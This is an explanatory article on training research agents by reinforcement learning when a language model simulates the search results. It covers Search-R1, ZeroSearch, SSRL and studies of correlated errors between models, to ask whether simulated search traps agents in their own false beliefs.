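# Closed epistemic loops when a language model simulates the search results an agent trains on

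## How research agents are trained to search

A search agent is a language model that answers a question over several turns of issuing search queries, reading the results and reasoning about them. The "deep research" products that write cited reports are search agents, and so are many smaller open models that universities and companies have released since early 2025. Connecting a language model to a search engine does not make it search well, so developers train the skill, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores the answers, and an update makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well.

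A research agent needs something to search during training. This can be the live web or a stored collection of text, but some developers now use a second language model, called a simulator, to write the search results. The simulator draws on what it learned in its own training, and the agent may have learned from much of the same text, including its mistakes. A closed epistemic loop is a training set-up in which an agent's evidence comes from beliefs it largely shares, so the evidence seldom corrects it. Whether simulated search creates such a loop, and whether the loop does any harm, depends on details of the training.

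### One question, from query to answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full record of an agent working on a trivia question, which asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The agent first reasons that it must find out who the singer is. It then writes a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two markers that the surrounding software recognises. The software halts the model, runs the query and adds the retrieved text to the agent's context. The text names Britney Spears. The agent reasons again, searches for her birthplace and receives a passage that gives it as McComb, Mississippi.

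The model could have answered after the second search, but it ran a third, on McComb itself, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a check on its own conclusion. It then answered "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference answer stored with the question. Search-R1's default budget is four actions, so three searches and an answer are the most it allows. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a comparison of ways to train search agents, still uses Search-R1 as a baseline, at about two searches per question.

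Jin and colleagues also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning with no search tool. On the Curious question, it identified Beyoncé and answered Houston. This answer is a false parametric belief. A parametric belief is what a model would say from its trained weights alone, with no document in its context.

A prior is the agent's parametric belief about a question, and its confidence in that belief, before it reads any search results. A single answer of "Houston" does not show how confident the agent is. A tester could ask the question a hundred times without a search tool and count how often the agent answers Houston. If it does so ninety times, a document that says McComb has a much stronger prior to overcome than if it does so thirty times, even if Houston is the most common answer in both cases.

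Models as small as Qwen2.5-7B, the seven-billion-parameter model in the example, often answer incorrectly from their weights alone. When Jin and colleagues asked it directly, it got 18% of answers right on average across seven test sets, while the best search agent they trained from it got 43%. Larger models know more, but developers then look for harder questions. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) had a strong reasoning model try each of their machine-written questions without tools, and threw out the ones it could answer. On the questions that remain, a model's prior tends to be missing or false, so a correcting document is most useful there.

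### Learning from the final answer

Search-R1 takes its training questions from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. Each attempt earns 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, a training score that depends only on the final answer and not on how the agent used its sources.

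GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the agent make several attempts at the same question (five in Search-R1's runs) and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose one attempt reaches McComb and four end elsewhere. The average is 0.2, so the successful attempt is 0.8 above it and each failure is 0.2 below. GRPO then updates the agent so that the words it wrote in the successful attempt, including its queries and reasoning, become more likely, and the words it wrote in the other four become less likely. If all five succeed or all five fail, the scores don't differ and the agent has nothing to learn from, and Gao and colleagues drop such questions from the batch. Search-R1's default algorithm, PPO, replaces the group average with a second network's estimate of the expected score, with the same general effect.

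In symbols, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a question, y an attempt with its retrieved text, and r the score. The second term penalises the agent π for drifting from a reference model π₀, and Search-R1 sets its weight β at only 0.001. A run lasts 500 steps with batches of 512, or at least a quarter of a million attempts.

An agent that ignored every passage and answered "McComb, Mississippi" from memory would earn the same score of 1 as the agent that looked it up.

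Search-R1 excludes retrieved text from the training update, which is computed only from the words the agent wrote. When Jin and colleagues removed this exclusion, average accuracy fell from 43% to 34%. The exclusion also blocks the most obvious way a false document from a simulator could do damage, because the agent is never trained to reproduce its search results. A bad document can shape the agent only indirectly, through the habits of searching and reading that earn reward when documents like it are returned.

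### Who writes the documents

When an agent trains with a live search engine, the engine ranks pages that people have published on the web, and the agent reads them. Nobody chose this text for the agent's benefit.

A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of documents that the training software searches locally. Search-R1 uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the agent reads text that Wikipedia's editors wrote. A retrieval model compares the query with the stored passages and returns the three closest. Newer projects store more than Wikipedia. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds a collection of scientific papers. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains on ClueWeb22, a snapshot of the web, and switches to live search for testing.

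A search simulator is a language model that writes documents in response to each query. The best-known example is ZeroSearch, from Alibaba. More recently, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presented a single model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including search, for training agents.

Developers use the word "simulated" loosely, so it doesn't reliably show whether a language model wrote the search results. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes an offline "simulated" environment that contains Wikipedia text and cached web results. No language model makes up the results there, so it counts here as a frozen corpus. Human-written text contains many errors too, and the web now holds a good deal of machine-written text, but there is no particular reason for an error in a stored encyclopedia article to match the agent's own errors.

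### Why developers leave live search

Researchers most often cite cost as their reason for simulating search. Each attempt an agent makes during training may trigger several searches, and commercial search services charge by the call. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of about 64,000 queries at $586.70 through a commercial Google service, compared with $70.80 to rent the processors for its largest simulator. But the gap depends on the price per call. *OffSeeker* (2026) estimates training costs at $1 per thousand calls. At that rate, the same queries would cost about $64, slightly less than the processors.

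Longer runs raise search costs. *OffSeeker* assumes 15 searches per task and notes that its totals leave out all exploratory experiments, so actual costs are probably much higher. Agents also now make more tool calls per attempt, and Gao and colleagues recorded more than 100 in single training attempts. Ai2, an American research institute, put the search fees in its experiments with a recent agent, DR Tulu 2, at $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web, according to the announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Allen AI、DR Tulu 2とDR-Anythingを公開* (2026).

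Live search can also be slow and unreliable. Search services limit how many requests a customer may send, which is a problem when hundreds of attempts run in parallel, and *REDSearcher* cites unstable interfaces as well as expense as problems. Reading the pages takes time too. In *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), each web request returned about 10,000 tokens of text for a separate model to summarise. One training iteration took about 2,100 seconds until the developers moved the summarising to an outside service, which cut it to about 590. They also found that live search can return the benchmark answers themselves, which spending more money does not solve.

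Sun and colleagues object that nobody controls the quality of the documents a search returns, and that unpredictable documents make training noisy and unstable. Gao and colleagues give the example of China's medal count at the 2012 Olympics. Some pages list 38 golds, 27 silvers and 22 bronzes, while others list 39, 31 and 22. The counts differ because of later disqualifications for doping, and an agent has to discover that before it can choose between them. Such conflicts are a nuisance for an engineer who wants a smooth training curve, but they also let the agent practice working out why sources disagree and which to believe, as a research agent needs to do.

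Search agents trained without the live web can do about as well on standard tests as those trained with it. Gao and colleagues trained the same agent design on stored Wikipedia text and on the live web, then tested both on the live web. At seven billion parameters, the Wikipedia-trained agent got 62.9% of answers right, as judged by a language model, and the web-trained agent got 61.7%. At 14 billion, the figures were 65.6% and 64.5%. The questions are mostly encyclopedic and have settled answers, so they test whether an agent can find a fact more than how it copes with a source that contradicts it.

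Many developers therefore settle for a frozen corpus, which seems to solve most of the problem but can return only what somebody stored. For example, *MTA-Agent* (2026) avoids search fees by replaying saved tool responses. It picks the response whose original query is most similar to the new one, and the agent gets an error message if none is similar enough. A simulator can return something for any query. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, lists cheap and unlimited attempts as the main attraction of simulators. Developers can also ask a simulator for better or worse documents, which they can't do with Google or a stored copy of Wikipedia.

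### The 2022 precursor

The idea that a model could write the documents it reads predates current search agents. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) asked InstructGPT, a now-superseded OpenAI model, to write a background document for a question, then had the same model read the document before answering. They wanted to improve its answers, not to train an agent, but Sun and colleagues cite their work for the premise that a language model can produce relevant documents on request.

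On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 20.9% when the model answered directly to 28.0% when it first wrote a document to read, close to the 28.8% it reached with documents from Google. On WebQuestions, another test set, it rose from 18.6% to 24.6%. The same model wrote and read the documents, with no new information from outside. Yu and colleagues argue that accuracy rose because writing a document is closer to the model's original training than answering a bare question is, and so draws out more of the information already in its weights.

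A document that comes wholly from a model's own beliefs can still help that model by surfacing a fact that a quick answer would have missed, but it cannot supply a fact the weights lack. Yu and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained a smaller model to read the documents. It scored 45.6% on Natural Questions with generated text and 50.1% with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a gap they attributed mainly to questions whose answers change over time. They also warned that generated documents can be stale or invented, and that their sameness may bias answers towards common names and terms. Those warnings concerned single answers, but simulated search uses the same kind of document in training, where it can affect how an agent treats every source it reads afterwards.

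### The worry in four claims

In the fragrance example, a simulator that also links Curious to Beyoncé could replace the stored Wikipedia text. It would generate results only from its weights. The first search would return a fluent passage about Beyoncé's perfume, and the second would correctly give her birthplace as Houston. The agent would answer Houston and score zero, because the reference answer, McComb, came from outside the loop. The score would therefore provide some true information, but nothing the agent read could have led it to McComb.

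The worry generalises from cases like this one, and it needs four separate things to be true:

1. **Inherited beliefs.** The documents a simulator writes carry its own parametric beliefs, false ones included.
2. **Shared errors.** The simulator and the agent hold many of the same false beliefs, so a simulated document often repeats the agent's mistake where an independent source would have exposed it.
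3. **Learned reliance on agreement.** An agent trained on such documents comes to treat a document's agreement with its prior as a sign that the document is correct.
4. **Poor handling of surprising sources.** When the agent later searches the real web, it wrongly discounts documents that are true but contradict a belief it holds with confidence.

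## Where the content of a simulated search result comes from

The first claim, about inherited beliefs, is easiest to accept for a simulator like the one in the fragrance example, which wrote its results from its weights alone. ZeroSearch also puts the reference answer to every training question into its simulator's prompt. Given the Curious question, that simulator would probably have included McComb somewhere in its results, whatever its weights encoded about the perfume.

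Sun and colleagues built ZeroSearch on the premise that simulated documents differ from real search results mainly in style. If so, a small amount of training on real results should remove most of the difference. The first claim implies that the facts differ too.

### Building the simulator

Sun and colleagues first collected real search results. They had a language model answer questions over several turns using a real search engine, then extracted each query and paired it with the documents the search engine returned.

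A language model then judged each document on its own. If the document contained enough information to answer the query, it counted as useful, and otherwise as noisy. Nothing in this test asks whether the document is true. A page that gives the wrong birthplace for a singer still has enough information to answer a query about her birthplace, so the judge could well label it useful. (The paper's introduction describes the two kinds a little differently, as documents that lead to correct and to incorrect answers.)

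Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5, with three, seven and 14 billion parameters, training them further on a narrow set of examples so that they could write both kinds of document on request. They call this training lightweight, and its main purpose was to match the style of real search results. When they only instructed a model to imitate Google, the text was noticeably unlike real results, and agents that trained on it did worse. After fine-tuning, the simulator's weights stay fixed while the agent trains.

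During the agent's training, the software inserts each query into a standard prompt. The prompt describes the model as the Google search engine and requests five documents of about 30 words each, roughly the length of a search-result snippet. The developers control the quality of the results by changing one word in the prompt, which requests either "useful" or "noisy" documents. The prompt also contains the question the agent is trying to answer and its reference answer. Sun and colleagues say they include both to extend the simulator's knowledge, so they evidently did not expect the knowledge in its weights to be enough.

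### The noise schedule

Sun and colleagues make the search results worse as training goes on, so that the agent first learns how to search at all and later learns to cope when a search fails. The chance of noisy documents at training step i is

p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) · (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

where p_s and p_e are the chances at the start and end of training, m is the total number of steps, and b, which is 4 by default, sets how sharply the curve bends upwards.

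For agents with seven billion parameters, p_s is 0 and p_e is 0.75, and a run lasts 200 steps. At step 100, i/m is 0.5, and 4 to the power of 0.5 is 2. The fraction is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or one third, and a third of 0.75 is 0.25. So halfway through training, a quarter of searches return noisy documents. The share reaches about 46% by step 150 and 75% at the end. It averages about 29% over the whole run, so most of what the agent reads comes from the "useful" prompt. The three-billion-parameter Qwen agents train on an easier schedule that ends at 25%.

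"Noisy" here mostly means uninformative. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, and the noisy documents mention prize money, the 1978 runner-up and the awards ceremonies. None of them gives a name, right or wrong, for the 2018 runner-up. The schedule therefore gives an agent plenty of practice with searches that don't return an answer, but little with documents that support a wrong one.

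### Style, answer and everything else

A useful document gets its style from the real search pages used to fine-tune the simulator. Its final answer comes from the training dataset, where people wrote or marked the answer while reading Wikipedia text. The rest comes from the simulator's weights.

The supplied answer is only a few words long, but it gives the simulator a fact from outside the loop. Suppose the agent and the simulator would both answer that Chris Froome came second in the 2018 Tour de France. The simulator's prompt contains the name of the real runner-up, Tom Dumoulin, so a useful result will normally include it and contradict the agent's answer. The first claim is therefore mostly false of ZeroSearch for the final answers to training questions.

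The text around the answer is much less reliable. Sun and colleagues print two sets of useful documents from their 14-billion-parameter simulator, the largest of the three, and both contain errors. The Tour de France set correctly puts Dumoulin second but lists the winner, Geraint Thomas, third. Another document in that set names Étienne Thobois as the event's new president, but he is an Olympic organiser who has never run the Tour.

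The other set answers a question about the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*. The useful documents correctly name *The Angel of Darkness*, but one dates it to 1994 instead of 1997. The first novel came out in 1994, so the simulator seems to have mixed up the two. One of the noisy documents for the same question dates *The Alienist* correctly. A noisy document can be more accurate than a useful one on a point like this because the labels only reflect whether a document contains the answer.

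Two examples are too few to establish an error rate, but Sun and colleagues chose them to show how good the useful documents are, so they are unlikely to be unusually bad. Neither mistake would lower the agent's reward in training. An agent that reads that Thomas came third, believes it and answers "Tom Dumoulin" gets the full reward.

The agent's own query can also add content. If an agent searches for "Beyoncé Curious perfume launch", a real search engine can return only published pages, which will probably be about Beyoncé's perfumes or about Britney Spears, whose perfume Curious is. A simulator can write an account of the launch, repeating a false belief that came from the agent's query. *SSRL* (2025) uses one model as both agent and simulator, so the agent writes its own search results from what it already knows.

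### A two-hop question, sentence by sentence

A two-hop question requires finding one fact in order to look up another. Sun and colleagues give the example of asking where the soprano Clara Novello's father was born. Her father was Vincent Novello, who was born in London. If this were a training question, the simulator's prompt would contain the question and the answer "London, England", but not the father's name.

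The table below takes apart an invented result of the kind a simulator might write for the query "Clara Novello father".

| Part of the result | Origin |
|---|---|
| "Clara Novello (1818–1908) was an English soprano." | Her name is in the question and the query. The dates and profession come from the simulator's weights. |
| "Her father was the organist and music publisher Vincent Novello." | The simulator's weights. Neither the question nor the reference answer names him. |
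| "He was born in London, England." | The reference answer, from the dataset. |
| "He died in Nice in 1861." | The simulator's weights. |
| The short length, the bracketed dates and any sentence that breaks off in the middle | Real search pages, by way of fine-tuning. |

The simulator wasn't given the name of Clara's father, Vincent Novello, which is needed to answer the question properly. The reference answer does little to identify him, because many musicians were born in London. The simulator might confuse him with Clara's brother Alfred, also a music publisher born in London, and write that Alfred was her father. The agent would then answer "London, England" and earn the full reward after reading a false statement about the family. A stored copy of Wikipedia would have been much less likely to contain that error.

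ZeroSearch, like Search-R1, excludes the documents from the training update, but the update does cover the agent's reasoning, where agents usually restate what they have read. If the agent writes "Clara Novello's father is Alfred Novello" and then reaches a correct answer, training on that attempt makes the sentence very slightly more likely. A false statement like this one would have to recur often to matter.

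For some questions, the answer narrows down the intermediate fact much more. Another example from Sun and colleagues is the question of who is married to the actor who played the sergeant major in *We Were Soldiers*, for which the reference answer is Katharine Ross. A simulator that can't reliably recall the cast can still infer the right actor if it can recall that Ross is married to Sam Elliott. The error rate for intermediate facts therefore depends on the mix of questions, and Sun and colleagues do not measure it.

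A simulator that has the final answer can also reveal it too early. In the table, the agent asked only about the father but also received his birthplace, so it had no reason to search again. ZeroSearch's prompt contains no rule against this. *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s simulator is trained on search examples that also include the reference answer, but with an instruction not to leak it. When a query is unrelated to the answer, that simulator notes the mismatch in its written reasoning and checks that the snippets don't give the answer away.

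### What a simulator cannot return

A simulator's weights contain nothing about events after its training ended. A simulated search result can include such an event only if the prompt mentions it. ZeroSearch's training questions come from datasets older than its simulator.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that go out of date, such as a company's quarterly revenue or whether a person is still alive. Without search, the models checked claims with similar accuracy, although one was about 15 times the size of another. Search raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for the smaller of these two, Qwen3-8B, and by 42 for the larger, gpt-oss-120b. A bigger simulator would therefore probably not be much more accurate about recent facts.

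In *Search From the Start* (2026), a 3.3-billion-parameter model without a search tool answered 24% of questions correctly when the answer never changes, and 4.5% when it changes quickly. Missing knowledge explains only part of that drop. A smaller model that could search also fell, from 43% to 9%, so questions about fast-changing facts are hard for small models even with search. Still, one of the main reasons to search is that the world may have changed since a model's training, and a simulator cannot give an agent practice at discovering such changes.

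When a real search engine has no page on an obscure subject, it returns irrelevant pages or nothing. ZeroSearch's prompt requires five documents, so a simulator that lacks a fact is likely to make one up.

*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) gives some idea of how often model-written documents contain the right facts. It studies a technique in which a model writes an imaginary document about a claim, and that text is then used to search for real documents. Human annotators found at least part of the dataset's stored evidence in the imaginary documents for 51% of claims in one set of results and 60% in another. A document without that evidence can still be true, but the paper's printed examples of such documents contain factual errors. ZeroSearch's simulator should do better on the final answer, which is in its prompt, but it has no such advantage on other facts.

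A simulator also cannot supply disagreement between independent authors. The web pages that disagree about China's medal count at the 2012 Olympics came from different authors writing at different times. ZeroSearch's simulator writes all five documents in one pass, so the first is already in its context when it starts the second. It could produce two different medal counts, but the agent would have no independent authors to compare and no reliable publication dates.

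The best measurement of this narrowness comes from outside the work on training agents. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 language models with Google on 155 topics, which range from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They gave each model 200 differently worded prompts per topic, split the responses into single claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They did the same with the top 40 pages from Google. Their measure of diversity is

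D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If a source makes K different claims equally often, D equals K, and if it keeps repeating a few favourites, D is lower. It can be read as the effective number of different claims.

Google's pages had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied of the models. Most models scored far lower. Wright and colleagues estimate, using a statistical model, that a typical language model answering from its weights scores about 940. Larger models were also less varied than smaller ones, which is a problem for ZeroSearch because Sun and colleagues got their best agents from their largest simulator. Diversity rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, which ZeroSearch's simulators belong to.

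However, different claims don't necessarily conflict. The study counts two different true statements about the Berlin Wall as two claims, so it is direct evidence that model outputs contain a narrower range of claims than the web, but only indirect evidence that they contradict each other less.

### How closely simulated results match real ones

The most direct test of simulated search is AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen team released with *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026. The team had strong agents carry out tasks from established benchmarks in real environments, and recorded each action and what the environment returned. The simulator being tested receives the history up to some point and the agent's next action, and has to predict what the environment returned. The benchmark has 2,170 of these test cases in seven domains, including command-line sessions, phone apps and web pages. About a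 fifth are searches.

GPT-5.2 grades the prediction against the real output, from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, which are format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism and quality (completeness without padding). The score is the average of the five marks, rescaled to 0 to 100.

Search was the hardest domain for every model. The best search score was 37.82, while the best scores in the other six domains ranged from about 55 to 70. The Qwen team's own large simulator earned that top search score, up from 30.81 before its special training, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.26. Factuality was the weakest of the five dimensions, and two other judge models also scored it lowest. It also stayed the weakest throughout the reinforcement learning of the team's smaller simulator, rising only from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5. These factuality results combine all seven domains, so they do not show how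 much of the low search score is due to false statements.

The score of 37.82 measures how closely a prediction resembles one particular page of results, not how much of the simulated text was true. The judge checks for the same facts and sources as in the real output, with the top-ranked results included and in a realistic order. Even someone who knew everything about a subject could not predict which pages a search engine would put first on a given day. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the difficulty partly to "constantly evolving web content".

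The marking rules probably widen the gap between search and other domains. For command-line sessions, the judge is told to accept any plausible contents for a file that the simulator has never seen. The search judge makes a similar allowance for dates and web addresses, but not for the facts in the real results. If a fact appears only in the prediction, the judge penalises it only when the real output clearly contradicts it. A true statement can therefore lose marks because it is absent from the real page or crowds out something that was there, while a false statement can go unpenalised if the real page doesn't address the matter.

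So the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often simulators assert falsehoods, but its results count against Sun and colleagues' premise that simulated and real search results differ mainly in style. The simulators scored lowest on factuality, and format was one of their two strongest dimensions, even though most of the simulators the Qwen team tested were far larger and newer than ZeroSearch's.

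Good style can also make an invented result harder to spot. The Qwen team tracked how a simulator answered one query, about the 2014 film *Big Eyes*, over the course of its training. At step 100, the results included a link to the film database IMDb with a plausible but made-up identifier. By step 200, the sites appeared in a more natural order and the snippets were closer to the real ones. An agent in training cannot detect a false link by opening it, because the simulator also writes the linked page. The team warns that simulating a real search engine may teach the agent invented facts that it later treats as true, and for its own search training it used worlds whose facts are all fictional.

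*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) avoids unpredictable web content by testing simulators on software. Its 400 samples come from 167 small tool environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. The simulator receives the system's complete state, the agent's action and the code that the action runs. It must predict both the message the agent will see and the new state. Running the code gives the correct result, so no judge is needed.

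Seven leading models, with extended reasoning switched off, got the new state right in 32.5% to 42.3% of samples. They were almost perfect when nothing changed, but got only 10% to 23% right when something did. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because a few values depend on when the code runs. In samples with three or more changes, four of the models got the state wrong but the message exactly right in 50% to 64% of their failures, so an agent reading the message would have had no sign that the state was wrong.

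Search results have no hidden state of this kind, and misreading code does not mean that a model has a false belief about the world, so *EnvSimBench* is weak evidence for the first claim. It does show that a simulator can make mistakes even when its prompt contains nearly all the relevant information, so supplying more facts would not remove every error.

It should remove some of them, though. *DeepStress* (2026), which uses model-written documents to test search agents, gives the writing model real evidence wherever a benchmark provides it. It warns that without such evidence, even the documents that are supposed to be correct may contain the writing model's errors, and that such documents may be cleaner and less diverse than real search results. Some of its evidence comes from the Wikipedia paragraphs supplied with HotpotQA, one of ZeroSearch's two training datasets. Those paragraphs contain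 the intermediate facts for HotpotQA's two-hop questions, but ZeroSearch's prompt includes only the question and the final answer.

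## Errors the simulator and the agent have in common

One of ZeroSearch's simulated documents lists Geraint Thomas third in the 2018 Tour de France, which he won. An agent that had learned the correct result would have to choose between it and the document, but an agent that had learned the same error would find no contradiction. The simulator's errors therefore close the loop only to the extent that the agent shares them.

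### How closed a loop is

The simulator and the agent share an error when they hold the same false belief. If the agent credits the fragrance Curious to Beyoncé and the simulator credits it to Rihanna, both are wrong, but they do not share an error, and the simulated document still gives the agent a reason to doubt its answer.

The correction rate is the share of the agent's false beliefs that a search result contradicts with the truth. For a simulator that simply states its own beliefs, this is

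correction rate = P(simulator is right | agent is wrong)

The correction rate counts only the agent's incorrect beliefs. A simulator with exactly the same knowledge as the agent would have a correction rate of zero, even if both were right about 95% of questions.

A closed loop requires both a low correction rate and evidence that comes from beliefs the simulator and the agent share. A search engine that returned only irrelevant pages would correct none of the agent's errors, but it would not support them either. It therefore matters both how many of the agent's errors the results correct and how many they repeat.

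Suppose an agent is wrong on 40 of 100 questions and a simulator is wrong on 30. If their errors are independent, the simulator is also wrong on 30% of the 40 questions the agent gets wrong, or 12, and corrects the other 28, or 70%. If the simulator instead repeats 24 of the agent's errors, and its other six errors fall on questions the agent gets right, it corrects only 16 of the 40, or 40%.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
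|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong, simulator right | 28 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Agent right, simulator wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Both right | 42 | 54 |

The simulators in both columns are 70% accurate, so a developer who tested only accuracy would miss the difference between them. The second looks better in one way, because it contradicts six of the agent's correct beliefs, compared with 18 for the first.

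### One model in both roles

The loop is most closed in *SSRL* (Self-Search Reinforcement Learning), where the agent is its own simulator. The agent writes its query, the search results and its answer as one continuous text, with no reference answer in its prompt. The reference answer affects training only through the reward, which, for an answer in the right format, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong.

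An agent that writes its own search results can still correct some of its errors, because a model does not give the same answer every time. When *SSRL* sampled 1,024 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, at least one was right for 87% of the questions in Bamboogle, a set of multi-hop questions. On a single try, the model got about 35% right. But taking the most common answer barely improved accuracy, however many samples were used, and *SSRL* suggests that the same wrong answers may keep coming back. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, "Houston", in 70 of 100 tries and the right one, "McComb", in 20. A search result from the same model will usually support Houston, and will support McComb only about one time in five. The real chance of a correction is probably lower, since the agent writes the result after its own reasoning and query, which may already mention Houston.

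The table gives average exact-match accuracy on six test sets. In the last column, search results from Google or a stored corpus replace the ones the agent would have written.

| Agent | Untrained, no search | *SSRL*, own results | *SSRL*, real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 46.8 |

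Three of the four agents gained 7 to 17 points from real search results, so training on their own text had not stopped them from using outside information. With real search, the smaller Llama agent also did better than versions of the same model trained with Search-R1 (at most 32.6%) or ZeroSearch (at most 34.0%). These results are strong evidence that closed training does not ruin an agent, at least on encyclopedic questions.

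Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, losing about three points with real results and nearly eight when *SSRL* capped real searches at three. *SSRL* suggests that the gap between self-written and real results may be the cause. The agent might have kept its own false answers when true documents contradicted them, or it might just have read unfamiliar text badly, and average accuracy can't distinguish the two.

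*SSRL* also tried training without reference answers, treating the model's own most common answer as correct, so no outside judgement entered the loop. Accuracy still rose, to 56.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, although the training questions came from the test benchmarks. This time, switching to real search lowered accuracy slightly, to 54.5% for the same agent and from 43.5% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. *SSRL* reports that these agents relied too heavily on internal knowledge, nearly always stopped after one query, and tended to pick a candidate answer first and then check it. This is roughly how one would expect an agent trained in a closed loop to behave, but *SSRL* did not test what the agents did when a document contradicted the candidate answer.

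Accuracy scores are not a reliable measure of how closed a loop is. In *SSRL*, when a frozen copy of the starting model wrote the search results, training collapsed after about 100 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B ended at 22.4% instead of 43.1%. The agent and the frozen copy started as the same model, so this loop was about as closed as the one that reached 43.1%, and something else must have caused the collapse. ZeroSearch also uses a frozen simulator, and its agents learn well, but that simulator has been fine-tuned and sees the reference answer. *SSRL* did not test whether either difference would have prevented the collapse.

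### Two different models

Using separate models for the simulator and the agent should open the loop somewhat, and more so if the models come from different developers. ZeroSearch allows a rough comparison between models from the same developer and models from different ones. Its default simulator is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, and most of its agents are smaller Qwen2.5 models, which probably learned from much of the same text. Sun and colleagues also trained agents from Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta developed.

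Sharing a model family with the simulator had no clear effect on how much simulated search helped the agents. If it did harm, the Qwen agents should have gained less than the Llama agents. Among base models with three billion parameters, agents trained on simulated search beat those trained on real search by 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Llama. Among instruction-tuned versions, the leads were 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.5 for Llama. The simulator was given the reference answer in every case, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of what it had learned in training.

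Multiple-choice tests show shared errors more directly, because it is easy to check whether two models chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used stored answers from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and about 14,000. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

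In the HuggingFace data, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, after accounting for accuracy and other features. Together they add about 14 points to the roughly 40% agreement between unrelated models, so using a simulator from another developer would remove perhaps a third of the agreement above chance. Models can also share errors without a published family relationship. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

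The 60% from Helm and the 60% in the worked example are shares of different sets of errors. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while the example counts all of the agent's errors, including those on which the simulator is right. If a simulator is wrong on half of the agent's errors and gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of that half, it repeats 30% of the agent's errors, gives a different wrong answer on 20%, and corrects the other 50%.

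Better models also make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the chance that two models choose the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

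This trend matters when choosing a simulator, because Sun and colleagues trained their best agents with their largest one. But a larger simulator makes fewer errors, so its correction rate could still rise while a growing fraction of its remaining errors match the agent's.

Goel and colleagues also tested 12 pairings in which a small model labelled examples for 15 language tasks and a larger one trained on the labels. The larger model gained less on tasks where the two had made similar mistakes beforehand (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy). The comparison with a search agent is loose, because the larger model was trained to reproduce the other model's output and a search agent is not. But the result fits the idea that a model has less to learn from another that makes similar mistakes.

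### Chance, guessing and attractive wrong answers

Many models may choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible, in which case random guessing is too low a baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to account for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They put the questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each, and compared all 703 pairs. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers coincide on each question, then measured how far the pair exceeded that level, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

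The average excess of shared errors was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the fifth whose writing was least alike. Tieman and Markou measured this likeness by compression, which detects sequences that recur across two texts. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference (0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other). A developer could use such a test to choose a simulator that shares fewer errors with the agent, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected.

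These corrected figures are much lower than those of Kim and colleagues, and they are too low for simulated search. If every model tends to give the same wrong answer, Tieman and Markou's method counts the agreement as background, but an agent that holds that false belief still gets no correction from any simulator. Their uncorrected measure is more relevant here because it counts all shared errors. It is the share of answer pairs with at least one error in which both answers are wrong in the same way. For four example pairs of models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, this share ranged from 2% to 47%, so the choice of models can make a large difference.

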